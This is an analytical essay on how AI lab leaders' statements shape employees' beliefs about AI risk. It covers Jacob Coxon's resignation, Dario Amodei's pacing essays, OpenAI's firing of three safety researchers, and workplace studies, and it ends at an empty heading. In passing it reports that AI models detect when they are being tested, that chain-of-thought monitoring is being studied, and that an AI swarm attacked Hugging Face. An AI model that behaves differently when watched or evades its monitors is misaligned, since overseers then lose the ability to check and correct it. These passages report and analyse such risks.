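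paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post that quotes much of the thread, picks out Coxon's description of Anthropic as the heart of it. People there understood the stakes, Coxon wrote, but believed that no one else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". He thought the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that private companies should not be making such decisions on their own.

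Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He had been there for four months, and staff have to stay for six. If he had waited, he would have received shares shortly before the company went public on 19 November. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused both companies in the same post, so they gave him no obvious motive. He also said he was leaving the industry. This makes his exit a strong costly signal that he meant what he said.

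In the interview he was milder about Anthropic's conduct than he had been on X. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The two statements are compatible if he thinks racing towards self-improving AI is irresponsible even for a company that follows all its procedures. But someone who read only the thread might have assumed he had witnessed a particular failure, and four months gave him little time to see one.

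Coxon told Axios that he left because of competitive pressure and because the models were becoming harder to monitor. He said the models detect when researchers are testing them, which he called "a daily fact of working with these AIs". Like Rahtz and Chan, he described evidence from his own work. He did not say that any leader's words had raised or calmed his fears.

People who still worked at the labs publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him admitting that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel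 Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Pachocki wrote that the time called for "extreme caution".

Hubinger endorsed what Coxon had said about people's beliefs, but not everything Coxon had said about the company. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", which is very different from saying it was gambling with people's lives. His 10% estimate is a personal judgement that no one can check, and he gave no sign that it had recently changed.

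The replies show that some of Anthropic's staff felt free to say in public that AI might kill everyone. This took only modest courage at a company whose chief executive had been warning of catastrophe for years. Admitting that the company had no plan probably took more, because it was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's official statement to CBS that week, in which the company described its safeguards as among the strongest in the industry. The replies also came before OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, so they are weak evidence of what employees there felt able to say afterwards.

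### Amodei's answer

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo.

In the essay he wrote that the 2023 calls to pause AI had made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He had changed his mind over the past few months for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He now thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

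He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

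Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is too harsh, since outsiders with an employee's access can find and report things a company would rather keep quiet, and Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. It is also unclear how much of Amodei's essay answered Coxon, because he had already signed the July statement, from which he took the idea of pacing.

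Anthropic's employees had heard warnings from Amodei for years. In an internal memo from 2022, he put the chance that AGI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). His reversal on slowing down is more informative than one more warning, which should barely change anyone's view. Employees who knew he used to think slowing down was pointless had reason to ask what he had seen to change his mind.

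The reversal has other explanations, though. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei asked for a slower one. The leading company can gain from a speed limit that applies to everybody, so Amodei might have wanted one even if he had learned nothing new. In *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, took the labs' warnings seriously but accepted that people could reasonably suspect the labs of marketing or of trying to shape regulation in their own favour.

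Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That period begins in March 2027. The prediction will be hard to test cleanly, because he said only that a swarm might be capable of this. But employees will learn more about his judgement from it than from his estimate of 20 to 30 percent, which they can't check unless the catastrophe happens.

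No message from Amodei to his staff about Coxon seems to have leaked. He told Fortune (2026) that he avoids "corpo speak" when he addresses them, and staff jokingly call his company-wide talks "Dario Vision Quests". The habit dates from when Anthropic was a small research group. In *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, Albergotti (2026) compared him to a "wise professor" who thought aloud on Slack and trusted people to keep it confidential. That must be harder now that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees.

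### Does candour keep beliefs accurate?

The best evidence that Anthropic's leaders have not lulled their staff comes from Coxon, who had every reason to accuse them of it but wrote that people there understood the stakes well. Hubinger's remark that his company had no plan for superintelligence is further evidence. Leaders who wanted to keep employees calm would hardly have chosen an alignment lead who posts such things, or told staff in 2022 that AI seemed more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

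However, staff may share Amodei's fears because they already held them when they joined. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, after almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled that an early summary of the hypotheses his team investigated there was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He had thought about the danger for years before he could attend one of Amodei's talks. Anthropic also screened recruits for their views, and a hiring manager described the culture interview to one candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

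Agreement also does not show that the shared belief is right. If a thousand employees put the risk at around 20%, their agreement would strongly support that figure only if each had examined the evidence. An outsider who polled them could not tell whether they had done so or had all taken the figure from the chief executive, in which case the poll would reflect a single estimate.

### The argument that a safer lab should stay in the race

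Leaders can be completely honest about the danger and still give their staff an account of it that leads to the same work every morning. In that account, the risk is real, but someone worse would build the technology if Anthropic didn't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, gives the fullest version, and it depends on five premises:

1. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI, and will do so whether or not Anthropic takes part.
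2. Those who would take its place are less careful.
3. A careful company at the front makes the others more careful.
4. This reduces the risk by more than the company increases it by speeding up the race.
5. Its leaders would stop if they came to think that nobody could build AI safely.

An employee who accepts all five can become much more afraid of AI without finding a reason to leave. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if Anthropic did not exist. Suppose that its research and example remove a share s of that risk, and that the extra competition then increases what remains by a share a. This gives

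risk with Anthropic = R × (1 − s) × (1 + a)

Anthropic lowers the risk whenever (1 − s) × (1 + a) is less than 1, whatever the value of R. If s is 20%, the company does more good than harm as long as a is below 25%. If s is 20% and a is 10%, it cuts the risk by 12%, which is 0.24 percentage points when R is 2% and 2.4 points when R is 20%. An employee whose estimate of R rises from 2% to 20% therefore has a stronger reason to stay.

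R matters again if everyone could stop together. A general halt would delay the medical cures that Amodei hopes for, so it is harder to justify against a risk of 2% than against one of 20%. Coxon's proposed temporary ban would be a halt of this kind. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He told Good Morning America that all the relevant players, including geopolitical adversaries, would have to agree to a pause and that others would have to be able to verify it, though he said they should "at least try". The account reconciles alarm with continuing to build AI largely by setting aside a general halt, which is the option that alarm would favour. Amodei still responded to new evidence, and by September he wanted AI to advance more slowly.

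The claim that others will build powerful AI anyway has some support from Project Maven, where Amazon and Microsoft took over the work that Google dropped. But many companies can analyse drone footage, while very few can build the most capable AI models, so losing one of those few might slow the whole field. Karpf objected that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which technologies are worth building. The belief can also be self-fulfilling if staff at every lab carry on because they expect the others to.

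Employees hear mostly from their own side about whether a replacement would be less careful. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" and that this could help justify pushing ahead. He is only one witness, but he had worked at both companies. In February each company's leaders had described the other as the less careful one, and they can't both have been right. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could believe this without thinking Anthropic careless, because the company in the lead would probably be the first to build a system capable of killing everyone, even if it took more care than its competitors.

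Amodei calls the effect of a good example the "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that other companies almost always become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. He also points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September, advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. His evidence on recruits is his own recollection, and the accord might have included evaluators without him. Companies can also copy each other's worse habits. Anthropic itself cited competitive pressure when it dropped its training pledge in February.

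The change to the pledge was one of nine complaints that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made about Anthropic in the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents them alongside Amodei's long reply. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and listed decisions that had cost the company money, including its support for SB 53, its strict safeguards against biological weapons and its delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had been expensive, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. If so, those decisions are weaker evidence of how careful the company would be when it had a free choice.

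Calvin's other complaints concern how much Anthropic speeds up the race. The company had made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, had a team designing its own chips, and reported that Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and had begun before the call for pacing. That may excuse them, but they still speed up the race. In his November essay, he concedes that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and says that Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy. He does not estimate the two effects (s and a in the formula), and no one else seems to have measured them. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their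 job.

The promise to stop is the hardest premise for employees to check. The pledge that Anthropic dropped was a written rule, and staff could have seen whether their leaders obeyed it. Now they mostly have to trust that Amodei would recognise when to stop and then do it. On the day of the stock market listing, he said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Its shares were worth about $1.76 trillion by that evening, so a long delay would now be expensive for thousands of his colleagues as well as for him. A former employee described the prevailing attitude to The Washington Post as "we're going to put on our capes", meaning that it was responsible for Anthropic to gain more power because Anthropic was the responsible company. People who think this way will tend to see each new success as a reason to continue.

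### Where the staff's account comes from

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's culture and wrote that Amodei's essays, memos and talks had established a set of beliefs that staff treat as obvious. Its examples were that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. None of these beliefs is about how likely a catastrophe is, but the first two support the case for staying in the race. If the newspaper is right, Amodei has influenced his staff's views on what to do about the danger at least as clearly as their views on how great it is.

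The interviews can't show whether Amodei persuaded employees or attracted people who already agreed with him. Palazzolo's *The Cult of Anthropic* called the company's employees perhaps the most ideologically devoted at any AI developer, but offered Amodei's talks only as one possible reason. The resignations don't show this either. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, although they held similar beliefs about the danger. Days later, *Second Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Quits* (Becker, 2026), published on the conservative site RedState, reported another departure. Stanciuc's explanation for Coxon's and Hubinger's different choices is that Coxon no longer considered the argument about competitors a good enough reason to keep working there, while Hubinger still did. A survey that asked them only how likely AI was to kill everyone would have missed this disagreement.

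One former employee does remember being persuaded. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes a chat with one of the founders in late 2022, when Vendrov was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI instead. Vendrov said that the government would do nothing about AI until it was far too late. The founder told him he was wrong, because serious people in Washington were watching closely, and added, "They trust me." Vendrov writes that, in retrospect, this was when he decided to join. He wrote this almost four years later and gives only the gist of what they said. The founder also seems to have said nothing about how dangerous AI was, but he convinced Vendrov that Anthropic was a good place to do something about the danger.

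## OpenAI, October 2026: three safety researchers are fired

Three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said the company had punished them for putting safety first. Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to judge which account is right, but colleagues who stayed had to work out immediately what they could still say and to whom.

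### Nine days in October

Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can catch an AI model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought, the notes it writes as it works through a problem. They also helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had allowed to examine internal records of the attack. Wang helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Wang also coined the term "pacing" and that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July statement that made it popular.

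The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on Thursday 1 October. OpenAI responded that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The same day, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who complained that Altman was "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". By the next morning, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had relayed reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers themselves said nothing in public for a week.

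Rumours also spread among OpenAI's staff. One apparently blamed the three for a leak behind a September article in The Information about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's Astra model. Another concerned the sharing of a board-level memo. In a post quoted by NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang wrote that people were hearing "vague rumors internally to discredit us". She did not say who was spreading them. If managers were, they were engaged in anonymous sensegiving. But colleagues could have come up with the same rumours on their own, through the sensemaking Weick described.

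The three wrote a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that they said oversaw safety at the company. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to keep its models monitorable, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. On Wednesday 7 October, according to the company, an unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

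On Thursday the researchers posted their letter on X, along with individual accounts of their firings. OpenAI replied there on Friday that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). In the same statement, OpenAI praised "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

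### Two accounts of the same conduct

| Point | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated violations of policy on sensitive information | A pretext for punishing people who put safety first |
| State of the rules | "Clear policies" | Policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing |
| Korbak's contact with METR | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no other reason |
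| Balesni's contact with outside groups | No details | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared company secrets |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | No details | She had asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Leak to The Information | No details | They were not the source and do not know who was |
| Whether staff can raise concerns | Yes, and OpenAI has never fired anyone for it | Former colleagues are now afraid to |

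The researchers admit to much of the conduct they think got them fired. Wang opened an executive's email, Balesni shared material with outsiders, and Korbak talked closely with METR. They deny that any of this broke the rules in force at the time.

The two sides contradict each other most directly about whether the rules were clear, but both could be partly right. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidential documents but no settled policy on what employees could tell an evaluator the company had invited in. The text of the policies, with the date of each change, would help resolve this.

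OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the three violated, when they did so or what information was involved. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company's Friday statement was no more specific about the grounds than its earlier ones. The researchers gave many more details but no supporting documents, such as Wang's request to IT or a message in which a manager approved what Balesni shared. If these records exist, they are probably on OpenAI's systems, and the three could hardly have taken copies without breaking another rule. METR could say how Korbak had dealt with it, but it declined to comment to NPR.

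The reasons for Korbak's dismissal are especially unclear. He says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, that someone also mentioned METR, and that nobody put anything in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it explained them to her. However, NPR paraphrased the company as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" the METR work, which suggests that the work was at least part of the problem.

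The fact that all three people worked on safety is only modest evidence of retaliation. Korbak's and Balesni's jobs involved regular contact with outsiders about sensitive matters, so they had far more opportunities than most employees to break a confidentiality rule. A company that enforced such a rule fairly might still fire people from the same small group. OpenAI's denial of retaliation is weak evidence against it, since almost any company would deny it either way.

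### How an unclear punishment can silence people

When a company fires someone for breaking a well-known rule, other employees learn that the company enforces the rule, and they can keep doing whatever it allows. If they don't know what the person did wrong, they learn only that similar conduct could get them fired, and they have to guess what counts as similar.

Suppose a test result worries a researcher at a lab, and she has five options, from telling her manager to sending raw internal documents to an outside evaluator. At first she knows that the company forbids only the last option, and that half of the people who break its rules lose their jobs. The company then fires a colleague who worked with the evaluator, without explaining why.

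She now thinks there is a 50% chance that the company still punishes only sending raw documents. She puts a 30% chance on the mildest act it punishes being sending an edited summary, 15% on discussing the result with the evaluator, 4% on objecting in a company-wide channel, and 1% on telling a manager. In each case, she assumes it also punishes all bolder acts. To estimate her chance of dismissal for an act, she adds the probabilities for that act and all milder ones, then halves the total.

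| What she could do | Chance of dismissal when the rule is clear | Chance after the unexplained firing |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her manager | 0% | 0.5% |
| Object in a company-wide channel | 0% | 2.5% |
| Discuss the result with the evaluator | 0% | 10% |
| Send the evaluator an edited summary | 0% | 25% |
| Send the evaluator raw documents | 50% | 50% |

If she is willing to run a 2% risk of losing her job over this result, she would have done any of the first four things before the firing, but now she will only tell her manager. She still thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, and only her estimate of what the company will punish has changed.

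Becoming more worried about the system would not lead her to do much more. If the personal risk she will accept rises in proportion to how likely she thinks the danger is, her estimate would have to rise from 20% to 25% before she objected in the company-wide channel, and to 100% before she talked to the evaluator. Even then, she would not send the summary.

Her silence may later lead colleagues to conclude that the test results are fine, much as polite farewells could mislead OpenAI's staff before they knew about the exit agreements. The firing would then have lowered her colleagues' estimates of the danger without giving them any evidence about it.

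OpenAI's messages dealt with only part of this uncertainty. An employee who believed the memo would still feel able to raise concerns with her manager, but she would not know what she could tell METR. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI had accused him of "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. Without a stated limit, employees could not tell how much they were allowed to say.

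Employees who remembered the firings of 2024 had little reason to expect a fuller explanation. When OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, that year for alleged leaks, it was also unclear what they were accused of leaking, according to Silicon UK.

The researchers may have added to the fear they were warning about. Wang told her former colleagues that "you could be next, without being told why", and anyone who believed her had more reason to keep quiet. She urged employees to "take a stand now", but as with the staff letter of 2023, each person would need to expect enough others to join in before acting.

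### The case for saying little

An AI company has to protect some information and enforce the rules that protect it. For example, detailed records of the Hugging Face attack could presumably help someone repeat it. If safety researchers could ignore confidentiality rules whenever they thought they had a good reason, the rules would not protect much, because people who leak usually think they have a good reason. OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", which is hard to dispute.

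The company also had reasons not to publish its evidence. Publishing it might have revealed the information OpenAI was trying to protect, and would have exposed the three researchers to detailed public accusations that they might want to contest in court. Employers commonly keep such matters private, and if OpenAI's account is right, its vagueness may have spared the researchers some embarrassment.

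Vague rules also have advantages. A company cannot list in advance every fact that might be dangerous if disclosed, and employees who know exactly what is prohibited can disclose everything just short of it.

However, these are better reasons for withholding the evidence than for withholding the rule. OpenAI could tell staff what they may send to an evaluator, and whose approval they need, without revealing anything about Korbak. It could have given each of the three researchers a written reason. It could also let an independent lawyer examine the evidence privately and tell employees whether it supports the company's account, as some staff asked it to do with the Pentagon contract in February.

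The best argument for vagueness is that it makes people careful, but how much care is useful depends on the information. A company loses very little if a salesperson is too cautious about sharing a price list, but if a researcher is too cautious about what they tell METR, the evaluator may miss a dangerous fault.

In their recommendation on open discussion, the researchers had asked OpenAI to "set out clearly" how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI agreed with their recommendations, both in the memo and in public. Detailed written rules would reassure staff more than this agreement in principle, because staff could compare the next dismissal with what the rules allowed.

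### Can anyone observe the chill?

The claim that OpenAI's staff became afraid rests mainly on what the three researchers said. They had evidently heard from employees, but those employees may not have been typical, and the researchers had just lost their jobs in a dispute with the company. Some employees were still talking to them, which also suggests that the silence was far from complete. Forlini described a debate "inside the walls of OpenAI" about why the three had gone.

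Current employees might stay publicly silent because they were afraid, because they believed OpenAI's account, or because they did not know whom to believe. Private records would be more informative, such as how many concerns employees raised internally each month before and after the firings, or how often they contacted METR. An anonymous survey of the same people in September and November would be best. If they had become less willing to report a problem while their risk estimates stayed the same, that would be the predicted chilling effect.

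Later departures would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI was already losing senior people. Its heads of safety and ethics and its chief futurist announced in August that they were leaving, in the same week as Brad Lightcap, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* cites a count of twelve executives who had left during the year, and a Financial Times report that repeated reorganisations had frustrated staff. A safety researcher who quit in November might have been reacting to the firings, to the loss of a team or manager, or to something else.

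Outside attention may have made some employees less afraid. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and wanted OpenAI to keep its model pause in place until there was independent oversight. With members of Congress watching, firing another safety researcher would be riskier for the company, so employees could reasonably think it less likely.

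The researchers had also warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict its access. In mid-November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of four outside assessors working inside it, so it did not cut METR off. But assessors rely partly on employees to tell them where to look, and the announcement could not show whether staff felt free to do that.

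## What studies of other workplaces found

Some studies of other workplaces included a control group, a private measure of what staff believed, or both. None of the episodes at AI labs had either.

### What leaders' words change

*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) describes one of the best experiments, run in a factory that makes steel and aluminium sections for large metal structures. The factory had 26 supervisors, who led 364 workers. Assistants phoned workers during the day and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to their supervisor in their last conversation. Thirteen randomly chosen supervisors then saw their own team's average answers as a bar chart in two private sessions six weeks apart. They set their own goals for the next round, and the graduate students who ran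 the sessions gave no advice. The other 13 saw no results until the project ended.

| Measure | Teams whose supervisor got feedback | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in the supervisor's talk (1 to 3) | 1.84, then 2.78 | 1.68, then 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in the supervisor's talk (1 to 3) | 2.27, then 1.41 | 2.38, then 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32, then 3.93 | 3.19, then 3.29 |
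| Outside safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01, then 7.79 | 6.23, then 6.09 |

Safety climate, the workers' shared view of how much priority their supervisor gives to safety, rose by 0.61 points in the teams with feedback and by 0.10 in the others. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for two meetings of under an hour. The audit scores are more convincing because two outside inspectors scored physical hazards without knowing which teams had feedback.

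The study covered only one plant, and the final measurements came six to eight weeks after the feedback ended. A planned follow-up after a year did not happen because the company changed owners. One supervisor who was about to retire refused to take part, so the researchers swapped his team with one from the control group, which slightly weakens the randomisation. They also report average teamwork ratings below 1 on a scale that starts at 1, so they made at least one mistake in describing or calculating the phone ratings.

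The workers never said how likely they thought they were to get hurt, which is a bigger limitation for the question about AI labs. They answered questions such as whether their supervisor insisted on protective equipment "even if it is uncomfortable". A worker whose supervisor starts talking about falls might conclude that the supervisor cares more than he used to, or that the scaffolding is more dangerous than it looks. Zohar and Polachek argue that workers watch for what their boss will reward, and that they learn little about this from official policy because nearly every company claims to put safety first. If so, supervisors can make a workplace safer just by changing what workers believe about the supervisors.

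Other experiments support this result. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn cite eight earlier studies that tested ways of improving safety climate and related outcomes, mostly through supervisors. Their own field experiment in health care, *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, worked at several levels of the organisation at once. Safety climate and behaviour both improved, though the results depended on how well the organisation carried out the plan. The researchers too were trying to raise the priority of safety, not to change anyone's estimate of a danger.

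Research on political donations comes closer to testing whether a chief executive can change employees' opinions. *Do CEOs Affect Employees’ Political Choices?* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang, 2017) found that employees gave almost three times as much money to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates. The study covered 2,287 American companies between 1999 and 2014, according to Science Codex's *Will CEOs Give Clinton the US Presidential Election?*. Like-minded people may work at the same companies, so the researchers also looked at what happened when a chief executive left, especially through retirement or death, which probably has little to do with the politics of the staff. The pattern held in those cases too, so hiring alone is unlikely to explain it.

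The main weakness is that donations are public. American campaign records name larger donors and their employers, so an employee might donate to the boss's candidate to please the boss. The researchers found the strongest influence at companies that openly campaigned for candidates, but open campaigning could both persuade employees and pressure them. Employees were 11.5% more likely to vote when their chief executive had donated. Voting records show who voted but not for whom, so this is evidence that chief executives get employees to vote, but much weaker evidence that they change employees' minds.

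In the published version of the same project, Fedaseyeu and his co-authors (2020) reported that employees whose donations conflicted with their chief executive's politics were more likely to leave, which is a sign of selection. They could not tell how many had quit and how many the company had fired.

Published statements of values seem to have much less effect. In 2011, 85% of S&P 500 companies advertised corporate values on their websites, and 70% mentioned integrity. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) found almost no relation between these claims and company performance. It also used survey answers from 410,521 full-time employees at 679 firms, and found that companies did better where employees agreed that "Management's actions match its words". A rise of one standard deviation in agreement was associated with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's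 q, a measure of how highly investors value a company relative to its assets.

An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011), bears more directly on whether staff adopt the company's message. It found no correlation between the values a company advertised on its website and the values its employees saw in practice. Managers' answers were no closer to the website than other employees'. The comparison was unusually direct for safety, one of the advertised values, because the survey asked whether the company was "a physically safe place to work".

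This evidence is broad but has several limitations. The firms in the survey had applied for a ranking of the best places to work, so they may treat staff better than most. Employees who are happy with their pay also tend to rate everything else highly, which the researchers tried to correct for. They acknowledged that only a field experiment could convincingly show that integrity improves performance. A website is also a much weaker form of communication than a chief executive answering questions for an hour.

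Sally Maitlis studied such exchanges more closely in *The Social Processes of Organizational Sensemaking* (2005). She followed three British symphony orchestras for two years, interviewing people and observing meetings, and compared how much leaders and other groups, such as the musicians, took part in sensegiving. When leaders and others were both active, they tended to arrive at a shared and detailed account of the issue. When leaders did most of the talking, people still reached a single account, but a narrow one. When leaders said little and others said a lot, people held several competing accounts and the orchestra acted inconsistently.

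Maitlis studied only three orchestras and had to judge for herself how rich each account was. The accounts people gave may have differed from what they privately thought. Her results still suggest that a chief executive can get everyone to repeat one explanation without much discussion, and that the explanation will probably leave a lot out.

### Insiders who believed in their own product

People who only pretend to share their company's beliefs should act differently when their own money is at stake. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used this idea to find out what bankers had really believed before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had been bundling mortgages into securities and selling them to investors, and many people later suspected that the bankers knew house prices were going to crash. If so, they should have sold their own homes or at least avoided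 buying more.

The researchers picked 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, as this bundling is called. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who followed other industries and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. They used public records to see which homes these people had bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

The securitisation managers did not sell early. In 2005, near the peak, they made 12.1 purchases of a second or more expensive home for every 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the gap with the analysts was statistically significant, but the gap with the lawyers was not. The managers' homes also did worse as investments than those of either group. Managers at firms whose shares fell most in the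 crisis did particularly badly.

The managers may have bought more because they were earning more. Their average recorded income rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16% for the analysts. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers were more cautious relative to their income, although the income data were patchy. The researchers also could not see whether someone had bet against the housing market in other ways. The managers' home purchases are also weak evidence of what they thought of the riskiest loans, which went to much poorer people.

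The study is strong evidence that these insiders did not secretly expect a crash, but it does not show why they didn't. Their employers may have persuaded them, sceptics may have left the business, or years of rising prices may have misled nearly everyone. In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that lawyers who specialised in property did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers did. These lawyers knew the market but did not package mortgages for a living. If that difference in work explains the result, the managers' jobs had distorted their view of facts that other experts could see.

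A job can shape people's beliefs by requiring them to argue for one side. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested this at four international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assigned 473 debaters to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them to estimate the probability that certain claims helpful to one side were true, and paid them for accuracy. For a motion on free movement in the European Union, one claim was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey saw the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, as more of a disadvantage than an advantage for their country.

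Debaters about to argue for a motion gave factual claims that helped it a probability 7.2 percentage points higher, on average, than debaters about to argue against it. Debaters also became more confident in the strength of their own side's case, and the two sides' estimates of how likely teams supporting the motion were to win most debates in other rooms differed by 5.9 points. The two sides showed no clear difference in how they divided money between charities.

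Hearing the other side for an hour did not close these gaps. The debaters listened and could list more opposing arguments afterwards, but the gap was still 5.1 points for facts and 7.9 for confidence. About 80% of that factual gap remained the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. More experienced debaters had roughly half the gap on facts but were just as biased about the strength of their side. The judges predicted the bias fairly well, so knowing about it does not seem to be enough to prevent it.

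This is much better evidence than Weick had for his idea that people learn what they think from what they say. The gap appeared before anyone had given a speech, so preparing the case was enough to produce it. Schwardmann and colleagues think this was partly because people come up with more arguments for their own side and then don't account for having searched harder for them.

The effect was modest, about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies, and it varied a lot from one motion to another. Nobody followed the debaters for longer than a day. The laboratory figures may also be too high. In one well-known experiment, people who argued one side of an invented lawsuit came to see that side as stronger, but when Hippel and Hoeppner repeated it in 2019, they found about half the original effect.

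By a rough calculation, if both sides moved equally, preparing to argue against a factual claim would lower a debater's estimate that it is true from 50% to about 46.4%, a likelihood ratio of 0.87. If the same ratio applied at an AI lab, it would lower an employee's estimate that a system is dangerous from 20% to about 18%. A reassurance from leaders who nearly always reassure should lower that estimate by only about one percentage point. An employee who spends fifteen minutes preparing to defend the system to a journalist could therefore lower their estimate about twice as much as the reassurance should, without receiving any evidence about the system.

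### Doubts that survived the official line

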